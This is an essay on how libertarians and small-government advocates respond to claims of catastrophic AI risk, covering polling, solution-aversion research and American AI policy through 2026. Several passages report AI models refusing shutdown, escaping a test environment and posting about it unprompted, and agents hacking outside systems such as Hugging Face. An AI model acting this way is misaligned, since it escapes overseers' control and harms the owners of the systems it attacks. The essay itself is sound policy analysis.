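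Some writers also assign the burden of proof to the other side and then treat the argument as won. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He answers that this extraordinary claim "requires extraordinary evidence". That is fair, because the book's title presents the outcome as certain. But the same demand is much weaker against a person who thinks the chance is 5%, since that person claims far less. Andreessen complains that believers fall back on "You can't prove it won't happen!", which would be a poor argument if they had no other.

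### Habits of the alarmed side

People who fear catastrophe also have bad habits, such as giving probabilities without explaining them. Soave asked of Hubinger's estimate, "How was the 10 percent figure arrived at?" Hubinger did not explain this in the post. A bare percentage looks like a measurement, but it only expresses how strongly one person believes something. Alexander's list of worried experts includes Paul Christiano, who put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50/50, and Kokotajlo, at about 80%. When people with much the same evidence differ this widely, their estimates depend a lot on who is making them. An estimate would be more useful if the person making it also said what would raise or lower it.

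Some of the language is also designed to frighten. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes a New York Times article by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who wrote, "We have summoned an alien intelligence". The word "summoned" suggests conjuring a demon, although people make language models by training them.

Detailed scenarios mislead because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. A story with five steps, each 70% likely given the earlier ones, has only a 17% chance of happening as told. Still, a scenario is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody has explained how AI could kill people. Sceptics sometimes ask for a mechanism and then dismiss any mechanism as science fiction, which leaves worried people no acceptable way to answer.

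People alarmed about AI also attack their opponents' characters. In October the psychologist Steven Pinker declined a public debate about AI and offered to exchange arguments in writing instead. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and that Pinker's public writing on AI "has been dishonorable". The reply was partly a joke, but readers learn no more about AI from an accusation of dishonour than from an accusation of greed.

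The label "denier" has a similar effect because it recalls people who deny the Holocaust or climate change, and so implies that the evidence is overwhelming and the doubter dishonest. The evidence for catastrophic AI risk is far weaker. The label describes Trump's "hoax" claim accurately enough, but it is unfair to Soave, who gives reasons for thinking the warnings are mistaken.

### A study of three manifestos

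*The Stories We Govern By* compares the two camps with a third that dislikes both. Ninell Oldenburg of the University of Copenhagen and Gleb Papyshev of Lingnan University in Hong Kong presented the paper at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* to represent people who fear extinction and Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* to represent accelerationists. For the third camp, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members worry about present harms such as surveillance and discrimination.

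Oldenburg and Papyshev read texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR closely, asking four sets of questions about each: what future it promotes, who wins and loses in that future, what part science and technology play, and how much people can still change. The answers to the first three differ sharply. MIRI values survival, Andreessen growth, and DAIR justice for marginalised communities. Andreessen treats optimism as a moral duty, and Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

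Their main argument is that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt each author's remedy, whether a worldwide off switch, free markets or grassroots resistance. They think this narrows the policies governments consider, and would prefer rules that officials keep adjusting as they see how AI systems behave in use.

Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that their study is small, calling it a snapshot. Three texts cannot represent three movements, and manifestos are more dramatic than most of what their authors' allies write. The study also does not trace how such stories reach policymakers. Its use of the word "determinism" is questionable. A doctor who says a patient will die without treatment is not a fatalist, because the point of saying so is that treatment might work. The warnings from MIRI and DAIR have the same form.

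The finding is more persuasive as a description of how the camps treat the positions between their own. The Daily Wire commentary makes the same complaint after many paragraphs about manipulation and communists. It calls misalignment the "core risk" of AI, asks for "some controls", and says the choice between Sanders's total control and conservatives who want to do nothing is a "totally false dichotomy".

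## Does dislike of regulation cause disbelief in the risk?

Critics often say that small-government writers reject claims of catastrophic AI risk because they dislike the proposed remedies. If so, a libertarian would find the same evidence more convincing if nobody were proposing a ban or a new federal agency. Psychologists call this tendency solution aversion, and they have looked for it in beliefs about climate change, air pollution and crime. The evidence about AI is less direct and comes mostly from opinion polls and the history of the people who first raised the alarm.

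### The experiments on climate and guns

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University's business school set out the theory in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others read about a free-market policy, such as one relying on innovative green technology. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), only 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the market policy. The type of policy made no difference among Democrats.

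Liberals showed the same tendency on the subject of guns. Participants considered violent home break-ins together with a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The samples were small, with 120 to 188 people per experiment. If 188 people had split evenly by party and remedy, each of the four groups would have had 47 members, and the true gap among Republicans could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 points. The result also doesn't prove that the Republicans reasoned badly. A reader who sees a carbon tax attached to a forecast may guess that an environmental campaigner wrote it, and so trust it less. Some people may also have understated their belief to show their opposition to the tax.

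Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, ran four more experiments, on how serious people think a problem is. When they attached a liberal or conservative solution to issues on which the parties had not disagreed, disagreement appeared. People played down a problem when the solution conflicted with their politics. They also exaggerated a problem when the solution suited them, an effect Kafka and her colleagues call solution attraction. These experiments are a better guide to AI than the climate ones, because AI had no long history as a party issue.

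### Ideology or loyalty

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion comes from a person's own ideology and is "not about being a part of a group". Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the group matters much more. According to his theory of cultural cognition, people judge risks in ways that fit the values they share with those around them. They have a good reason to agree with their friends, because one voter's opinion about climate change doesn't affect the climate but can harm the voter if it offends friends and colleagues.

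Kahan and several colleagues tested a version of this idea on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Everyone received the same scientific information about climate change. Some also learned that geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, might supplement cuts in emissions. This group was less divided than the control group over whether the science was valid, and slightly more concerned about climate change.

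If Campbell's theory is right, we should expect libertarians to doubt AI risk whenever the proposed remedy is a powerful state. Kahan's theory predicts instead that they will believe whatever their own circle believes, which could include the view that AI will kill everyone.

### Experiments that found nothing

Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested a different motive, self-interest. In the main part of their experiment, about 800 Americans could take a $20 donation away from a climate charity and keep it, and 41% did. A similar number could only choose which of two climate charities received the money. Everyone was then paid for accuracy in guessing how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming. If self-interest led to denial, people who could take the money would have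 guessed higher, to excuse themselves. They guessed slightly lower, 33 against 36, a difference small enough to be chance. They were also no more likely to choose a video that played down climate change.

This experiment was much larger than Campbell and Kay's, and it shows that people don't automatically adjust their beliefs to suit their interests. It is not a failed replication of their work, because nobody's politics were at stake. Twenty dollars may also be too weak a motive to change what someone believes.

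A closer test, *Conservative Opposition to Climate Policy May be Partially Threat-Based* (Jylhä, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), found that conservatives see climate policy as more threatening than other people do, and climate change as less threatening. The researchers then asked people to think about the economic or cultural consequences of climate policy, expecting this to make conservatives feel more threatened. It did not, so the experiment could not show whether feeling more threatened would have changed conservatives' opinions.

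Surveys alone cannot show whether dislike of regulation causes disbelief in the risk or the reverse. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, especially among Republicans and independents, but acknowledged that opposition to the policy might be reducing the belief. Presenting the issue differently may not persuade skeptics either. FORRT's replication database entry *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* lists a failed attempt in 2026 to reproduce the finding that conservatives are more receptive to environmental appeals that invoke conservative values.

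Disliking a proposed remedy probably lowers belief in the risk somewhat, at least among members of the public who have just read about both. None of these experiments included people who have thought about regulation for years, such as the analysts at Cato or the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

### What the polls show

If dislike of regulation causes disbelief in the risk, Republicans should worry less about AI than Democrats do, and they do worry less. In a poll taken on 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was narrower in an earlier YouGov survey that asked, without naming AI, whether a technology would end the human race; 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

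The parties may have moved apart recently. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), published before the September warnings, concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". Kafka and her colleagues would expect it to become polarized after Sanders proposed a pause and a ban on superintelligence. But President Trump called the warnings a hoax in the same month, and many Republicans may have believed him. In an experiment on climate change, reading a message that denied the problem reduced people's belief in it, most among conservatives. The polls can't separate these explanations, and because their questions differed, they don't prove that the gap grew.

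Politicians could also draw on disagreements people already had. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people's beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow party lines.

Other results fit the critics' claim less well. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. At least 13% must therefore support the standards without being concerned about survival, which is nearly half of those who aren't concerned. Some people evidently want safety standards for other reasons.

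Many people also accept the danger but doubt the remedy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep America's lead. A voter who fears both extinction and China can oppose a pause without denying either danger.

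Distrust of government does not seem to make people less worried about AI either. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that most Democrats and independents share this doubt, while Republicans are divided. Democrats, who worry more about AI, thus have less faith in the government's handling of it. This may be partly because people trust the government more when their own party runs it.

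Polls that ask about slowing or regulating AI in general find broad support. An Associated Press article in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), reports bipartisan concern about jobs but little confidence in either party to manage AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters want government regulation.

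Poll answers about AI risk depend heavily on the wording. Although 73% are "concerned" about human survival, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll that Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not list it. Many of them probably hold the belief too loosely for it to affect how they vote, so a party or dislike of a proposed remedy should easily change it.

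None of these figures covers libertarians alone, and party affiliation is a poor substitute. Republicans include both Senator Hawley, who wants AI developers to face more lawsuits, and free-market economists who want them left alone. Conservatism can even increase worry about AI. In five survey experiments, conservatives trusted AI less than liberals, apparently because they saw more risk in it.

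A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several thousand libertarians the same evidence about AI, then present the Sanders ban as the remedy to half of them and Hanson's liability formula to the other half. If the second group took the danger more seriously, dislike of the remedy would be affecting belief in the risk.

### The libertarians who worried first

Many early proponents of the idea that AI poses a catastrophic risk were libertarians or had libertarian sympathies. Yudkowsky developed much of his case on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, the community site he founded in 2009. About a third of the 1,090 people who answered LessWrong's 2011 survey called themselves libertarian, almost as many as called themselves liberal. Peter Thiel was one of MIRI's most important early donors. Yudkowsky once wrote that regulation causes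 many deaths that go unnoticed, while the public notices the few caused by a lack of it.

Solution aversion should have made these people doubt the danger, yet they accepted it. One explanation is that hardly anyone proposed regulation in the early years. MIRI planned to solve alignment itself, so a libertarian could believe in the risk without supporting a new agency. If so, solution aversion should have appeared later, when the proposed remedy changed to a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky still believed in the danger after he changed his mind about the remedy.

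Kahan's theory explains the LessWrong community more easily. Taking AI risk seriously earned a person respect there, but it might have seemed odd to colleagues at a free-market think tank. Two people with the same view of the state could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the risk because they had different friends.

Distrust of government can also raise a person's estimate of the risk, because someone who expects officials to be slow and incompetent will not count on them to stop a dangerous project in time. A critic in the effective altruism movement thought this had happened among Bay Area libertarians, whose forecasts often left out any government response. Another member of the movement, who shared the distrust, expected governments to regulate any frightening new technology, though not always thoughtfully. Distrust can therefore also reduce fear of AI, if the person expects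 the state to do too much rather than too little.

### Why pessimistic libertarians say little about the rest

Selection alone could explain why libertarians who campaign for AI regulation tend to be so pessimistic. Suppose that among 1,000 libertarians, 100 are very worried about AI, 300 are mildly worried and 600 are not worried, and that the same is true of 1,000 other people. Mild worry is enough to make the other people support regulation, but libertarians support it only if they are very worried.

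| | Supporters of regulation | Share of supporters who are very worried | Opponents of regulation | Share of opponents who are mildly worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | 100 | 100% | 900 | 33% |
| Others | 400 | 25% | 600 | 0% |

Among supporters, libertarians look four times as likely to be very worried, although the two groups have identical opinions. This is Berkson's bias, which appears when a person can enter a group with enough of either of two traits, in this case worry about AI or comfort with regulation.

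The right-hand side of the table is more useful for testing the critics' claim. If libertarians' beliefs about AI risk didn't depend on their dislike of regulation, libertarian opponents of regulation should be more worried on average than other opponents, because many of them would believe there is some danger and still oppose regulation. Hanson and Londoño fit this pattern, since both take parts of the danger seriously. If a survey found that libertarian opponents were at least as dismissive of the risk as other opponents, that would be evidence of solution aversion.

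The selection effect may not explain everything. One person who found it a plausible partial explanation still thought that libertarians working on AI risk were more pessimistic, even ignoring who was calling for regulation. But that group is self-selected too, since a libertarian who thinks the danger is small has little reason to join a field where so many colleagues want the government to act.

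### Money on both sides

Some opponents of regulation have a large financial interest in the outcome. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Google's published list of organisations it supports has included the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

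Those who warn of catastrophic AI risk also have rich backers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have both paid for warnings about the AI industry and also own a share of it through their investments in Anthropic.

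These payments do not show that money changed anybody's mind. Cato opposed regulation long before there was an AI industry to fund it, and Tallinn was worried about AI long before Anthropic existed. Donors usually look for people who already agree with them. Their money can change how often the public hears each side and which honest analysts have jobs. The AI companies are also divided, so we can't predict what somebody thinks of the danger just because they take the industry's money.

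### The same charge against the alarmed

Sceptics can reply that solution attraction may lead people to believe in the risk because they favour the proposed remedy. A politician who has long wanted to rein in technology companies will find it convenient if their products could end the world. Other motives can also favour belief. A safety researcher who has spent a career on the problem may find it hard to conclude that it is minor, and people who enjoy belonging to a small group that understands what everyone else has missed have a reason to keep believing.

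One way to correct for such motives is to give more weight to people whose belief is inconvenient for them. Those who are alarmed include Soares, who regards a state-enforced shutdown as a last resort, and Ball, who opposes nearly all other AI regulation. Those who doubt the risk include Newport, who wants the government to intervene but thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, and socialists like Seymour, who have no fondness for AI companies. Dislike of regulation cannot explain the doubts of people who want more of it. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, reports that the most common objection from students and passers-by is that AI won't be very powerful, which someone of any politics could believe.

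A belief can be true even if someone holds it for a bad reason. A parent who tells a child that smoking kills is right, even if they say it only because they hate the smell. Motives matter most when a claim rests on trust in the person making it, as Hubinger's unexplained estimate does. They matter much less for Hanson's argument that falling costs will make a pause harder to enforce, because anyone can check the prices. If a libertarian doubts the danger only because he fears the state, he gives other people no reason to doubt it. But anyone who points out his motive still has to show that the danger is real.

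## What American AI policy since 2025 shows about the state

Ball thinks a government can act narrowly and competently on catastrophic risk, while Hanson expects narrow rules to expand. American policy since 2025 provides some evidence, mostly from the disputes over whether Washington should stop the states from regulating AI and over what the president may do to an AI company he dislikes.

### The moratorium

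In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed such a moratorium in 2024, so that developers would not face different rules in different states while Congress decided what to do. In the Senate, supporters renamed the measure a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to new federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

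The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the measure, voted to remove it once he saw that it would lose. Many opponents also had concerns other than catastrophe, such as child safety or Tennessee's 2024 law against copying musicians' voices.

Federal law often overrides or bars state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a paper from the AI law research institute LawAI, argues that the moratorium was unusual because it covered so much and offered nothing to replace the state laws. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred the states from regulating fares, routes and services, but left them in charge of airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

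### Federalism against deregulation

A federal override of state AI laws expands central power to reduce regulation, so it divides people who usually agree. Small-government advocates often like federalism because a person or business can leave a badly run state, but this works poorly for AI because a developer cannot easily build a separate model for each state. The strictest large state may in effect set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. This is the best argument for an override, and it would be a good one even if the federal rule were no lighter than that state's.

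The argument against broad federal preemption is that Congress doesn't yet know enough to divide authority over AI between itself and the states. LawAI gives the example of electricity, which reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, states took over from 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over wholesale sales between states. Nobody could have worked out that division in 1890, before long-distance power lines existed. LawAI would therefore have Congress override state law one narrow area at a time, after deciding on a federal policy for each. Hayek could have made the same argument. A mistaken federal rule also applies everywhere, so no state is left without it for comparison.

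LawAI accepts that early state laws could lock in bad rules, but found in 2025 that those in force placed no significant burden on AI developers. The harm that the moratorium would have prevented was therefore mostly predicted rather than observed, as is the harm from catastrophic AI. Broughel and others want evidence of a substantial problem before the government regulates, but supporters of the moratorium did not hold themselves to that standard. They could answer that officials should bear the burden of proof, because a moratorium restrains officials rather than private citizens. That answer satisfies libertarians who see the states as just more government, but not those who value them as a check on the federal government.

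### What California and New York require

Three months after the Senate vote, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

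New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and its duties take effect in January 2027. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and the law creates an office to oversee the companies.

These laws are the best evidence that legislators can regulate narrowly. They apply to only a handful of companies, unlike California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Neither state requires developers to get permission before building or releasing a model, and the laws impose no obligations on a start-up with a small model.

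It is less clear that the laws are well designed. Under SB 53, a company that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured. The company must also report a model that deceives its developers in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had nothing to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, and also finds important gaps in the European Union's much longer law. Californian legislators chose a sensible danger to regulate but set the reporting threshold too high to catch early warnings. They could fix this with a short amendment.

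The fines are also small. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The maximum fine for one violation is less than a millionth of that. A company might obey anyway to protect its reputation or avoid creating evidence that a plaintiff could use, but the fine gives it hardly any reason to.

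### The rising price of an override

Republicans tried again in November 2025 by circulating new preemption language for the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress passed the bill without it. In December President Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them, and asked his advisers to write a proposal for Congress. They published this national framework in the spring of 2026. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so overriding them still depended on Congress or the courts.

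LawAI had explained that a Senate minority can block most bills by filibuster, so Republicans needed about seven Democratic votes and would have to offer some federal regulation to get them. Republicans have offered more regulation over time.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
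| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty to design against catastrophe, and a federal power to block models | No published text by mid-September |

The 269-page June draft named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as its targets, and no small firms. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

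The September talks involved Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, under the bill, the government could stop the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

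The Senate draft would let the federal government block new models, which California cannot do. If it became law, small-government advocates who wanted an override to reduce regulation would get this federal veto in exchange for removing some reporting duties. The delay is only part of the reason the terms got worse for them, since frightening new models and the September warnings also contributed. But it is no longer safe to assume that an override means less regulation.

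### Londoño and Thayer on trusting the market

The administration's policy changed in the same months. In April 2026 it became clear that new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses quickly and cheaply. Some officials then said the White House should regulate AI "like an FDA drug", meaning nobody could sell a model without approval.

Londoño objected in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He accepted that such models could let even an amateur criminal launch a large cyberattack, but argued that the government already had suitable tools. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with most leading developers to test their models before launch, and could warn the government and the public of dangers. He also argued that a licensing system would stifle uses that nobody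 could yet foresee. Thirty years ago, he wrote, no regulator predicted the online shops and small businesses that grew out of a lightly regulated internet.

Londoño is right that it is hard to plan around a government that changes its rules whenever a model improves. But he treats the improvement as a poor reason to change policy, when it is the sort of evidence sceptics have asked for. The tests he prefers also happen shortly before launch, which would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

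Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, had argued the opposite two weeks earlier in a Washington Examiner article, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). He wrote that conservatives have always passed laws to protect things they value, such as families and national security, and that markets depend on rules. He cited an experiment in which an OpenAI model refused to shut down, and a test in which Mythos escaped from its enclosed environment, then posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked. He concluded that doing nothing is not a principled stand.

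Thayer's evidence is mixed. Anthropic had told Mythos to try to escape, so only the public posting shows a model doing something nobody had asked for. Thayer also says Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 25%, but Amodei gave that number for things going "really, really badly", which is a broader category. Londoño wants the government to test models with the companies' consent, which is not "doing nothing". Thayer rejects "heavy-handed regulation" and asks for clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. The two disagree mainly about whether companies should be free to refuse.

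Thayer's list of problems goes well beyond catastrophic risk, though. It includes chatbots that harm children, a market with few competitors, and companies that use their terms of service to impose an ideology. Each may deserve a remedy, but a government that polices a company's ideology can easily abuse that power, as the administration had already shown.

### The punishment of Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models on classified data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he feared the military would use them for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic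 a supply-chain risk. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* describes the label as barring federal contractors from working with Anthropic in any capacity.

Small-government groups mostly sided with Anthropic, although many of them thought its warnings about AI were exaggerated. The Cato Institute joined a brief with civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Thomas Berry, who directs Cato's constitutional centre, wrote in *Cato Experts* that the department had punished the company for refusing to change its algorithm and guidelines, choices he considers protected speech. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued in a brief drafted by the law firm BCLP that the government's actions threatened the free market. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute criticised "flimsy allegations of national security threats" in *Anthropic’s Win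 Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made a narrower argument that does not depend on computer code being speech. Its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepts that the department needs strong powers over its suppliers, but points out that Congress defined supply-chain risk in technical terms and set procedures for using the label.

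Federal courts have ruled differently on the two laws the government used to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, calling the designation under one law "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing military tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

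The government has a reasonable case as a customer. An army should not have to rely on software its maker may disable, and the law professor Thomas Lee argues against giving AI companies constitutional rights in government contracts. But a customer who dislikes a product's terms can buy something else. Pressing other companies to avoid the seller goes well beyond that, and the public insults that came with the label make it look more like punishment. The Cato Institute's brief, *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), notes that Hegseth attacked the company's "virtue signaling" and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles".

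For small-government advocates, the most important feature of the episode is that it involved no AI safety law. The administration used procurement powers that Congress had already granted. Someone who defeats every AI bill may therefore feel that the industry is free, even though the president can still cripple a company whose policies annoy him. Londoño drew this conclusion in October in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits", that this endangers constitutionally protected expression, and that limits on the government are as urgent as limits on the companies.

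This fits his opposition to licensing. An official who could refuse a licence could punish a company by delaying its next model, without having to stretch a procurement law. But Londoño's argument is also a reason for small-government advocates to want legislation, since Congress would have to write the limits. It could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge. Existing safeguards were slow. Anthropic waited six months for the final ruling in California, and then lost in Washington.

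### Voluntary tests that work like a licence

The administration also gained power over new models without a statute. A draft order in May would reportedly have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew it on 21 May over fears that it would hold American companies back in competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that for several days observers thought David Sacks and Elon Musk had blocked the order.

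Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. It asks companies to let the government review the cybersecurity risks of their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly does not authorize a licensing or permit requirement.

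Four months later, Conner (2026) nevertheless called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published its testing framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Ball had made a similar complaint. Within a week of the signing, Heath (2026) had warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

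Companies that saw the government punish Anthropic will probably not treat a government request as optional. This supports the public choice view that officials expand their own discretion. It also counts against the hope that blocking legislation keeps the state out. Under a statute, companies would at least have known what the test was and how to appeal.

### Self-policing after September

Trump responded to the alarm of September 2026 with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor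 to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems get fixed. The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking systems in unintended ways.

On paper, the agreement resembles what Ball wants, but without the law. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it. Companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret. The timing was also unfortunate for self-regulation, because the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

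Sacks, who had accused the companies earlier in the month of wanting to form a cartel, now said they were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord only "a start". Under the accord, the largest companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards. This is less worrying than an agreement to slow down, and smaller rivals are free to ignore the standards, but it is still the kind of arrangement Yandle would watch.

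On the day the companies received voluntary safety guidance, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

Congress had still not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk by mid-November, when Londoño, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), considered what the newly elected members might do. Many of them wanted strict regulation, but the president did not and could veto any bill. Londoño saw this as a chance for a light law that addressed the main concerns. A stalemate is at least as likely, and it would leave the unpublished tests and the supply-chain label in place.

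### The test that has not happened

No AI catastrophe has yet tested an American law. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that it works. If AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without an effective law, and a law is equally likely to remove the danger completely or to do nothing, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the law works from 50% to only about 52.5%. The increase is small because ten such years would be likely even if the law did nothing.

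Evidence of abuse accumulates faster than evidence of success, because a company that officials mistreat can complain at once, as Anthropic did, whereas a success in preventing a disaster may never be visible. The record will therefore tend to make governments look worse at preventing disasters than they are. It also comes largely from one unusually erratic administration, so somebody who trusts a different president more may discount it. Small-government advocates have long answered that a power should be safe even in the hands of the worst person likely to hold it.

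Near misses could test competence more quickly. An agency that required companies to report every unauthorised attack by their AI agents could compare the reports with what later came to light, and learn within a year or two whether companies were hiding any. In 2026 much of what the public learned about such attacks came from the companies' own disclosures and newspapers.

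## Would engaging with regulation serve small-government aims better than denial?

A libertarian who wants only to keep the state small and people free could deny that AI poses a catastrophic risk, which removes the main reason for giving the government new powers. But if Congress passes a law anyway, people who denied the problem will probably have little say in what it contains.

### The case for taking part

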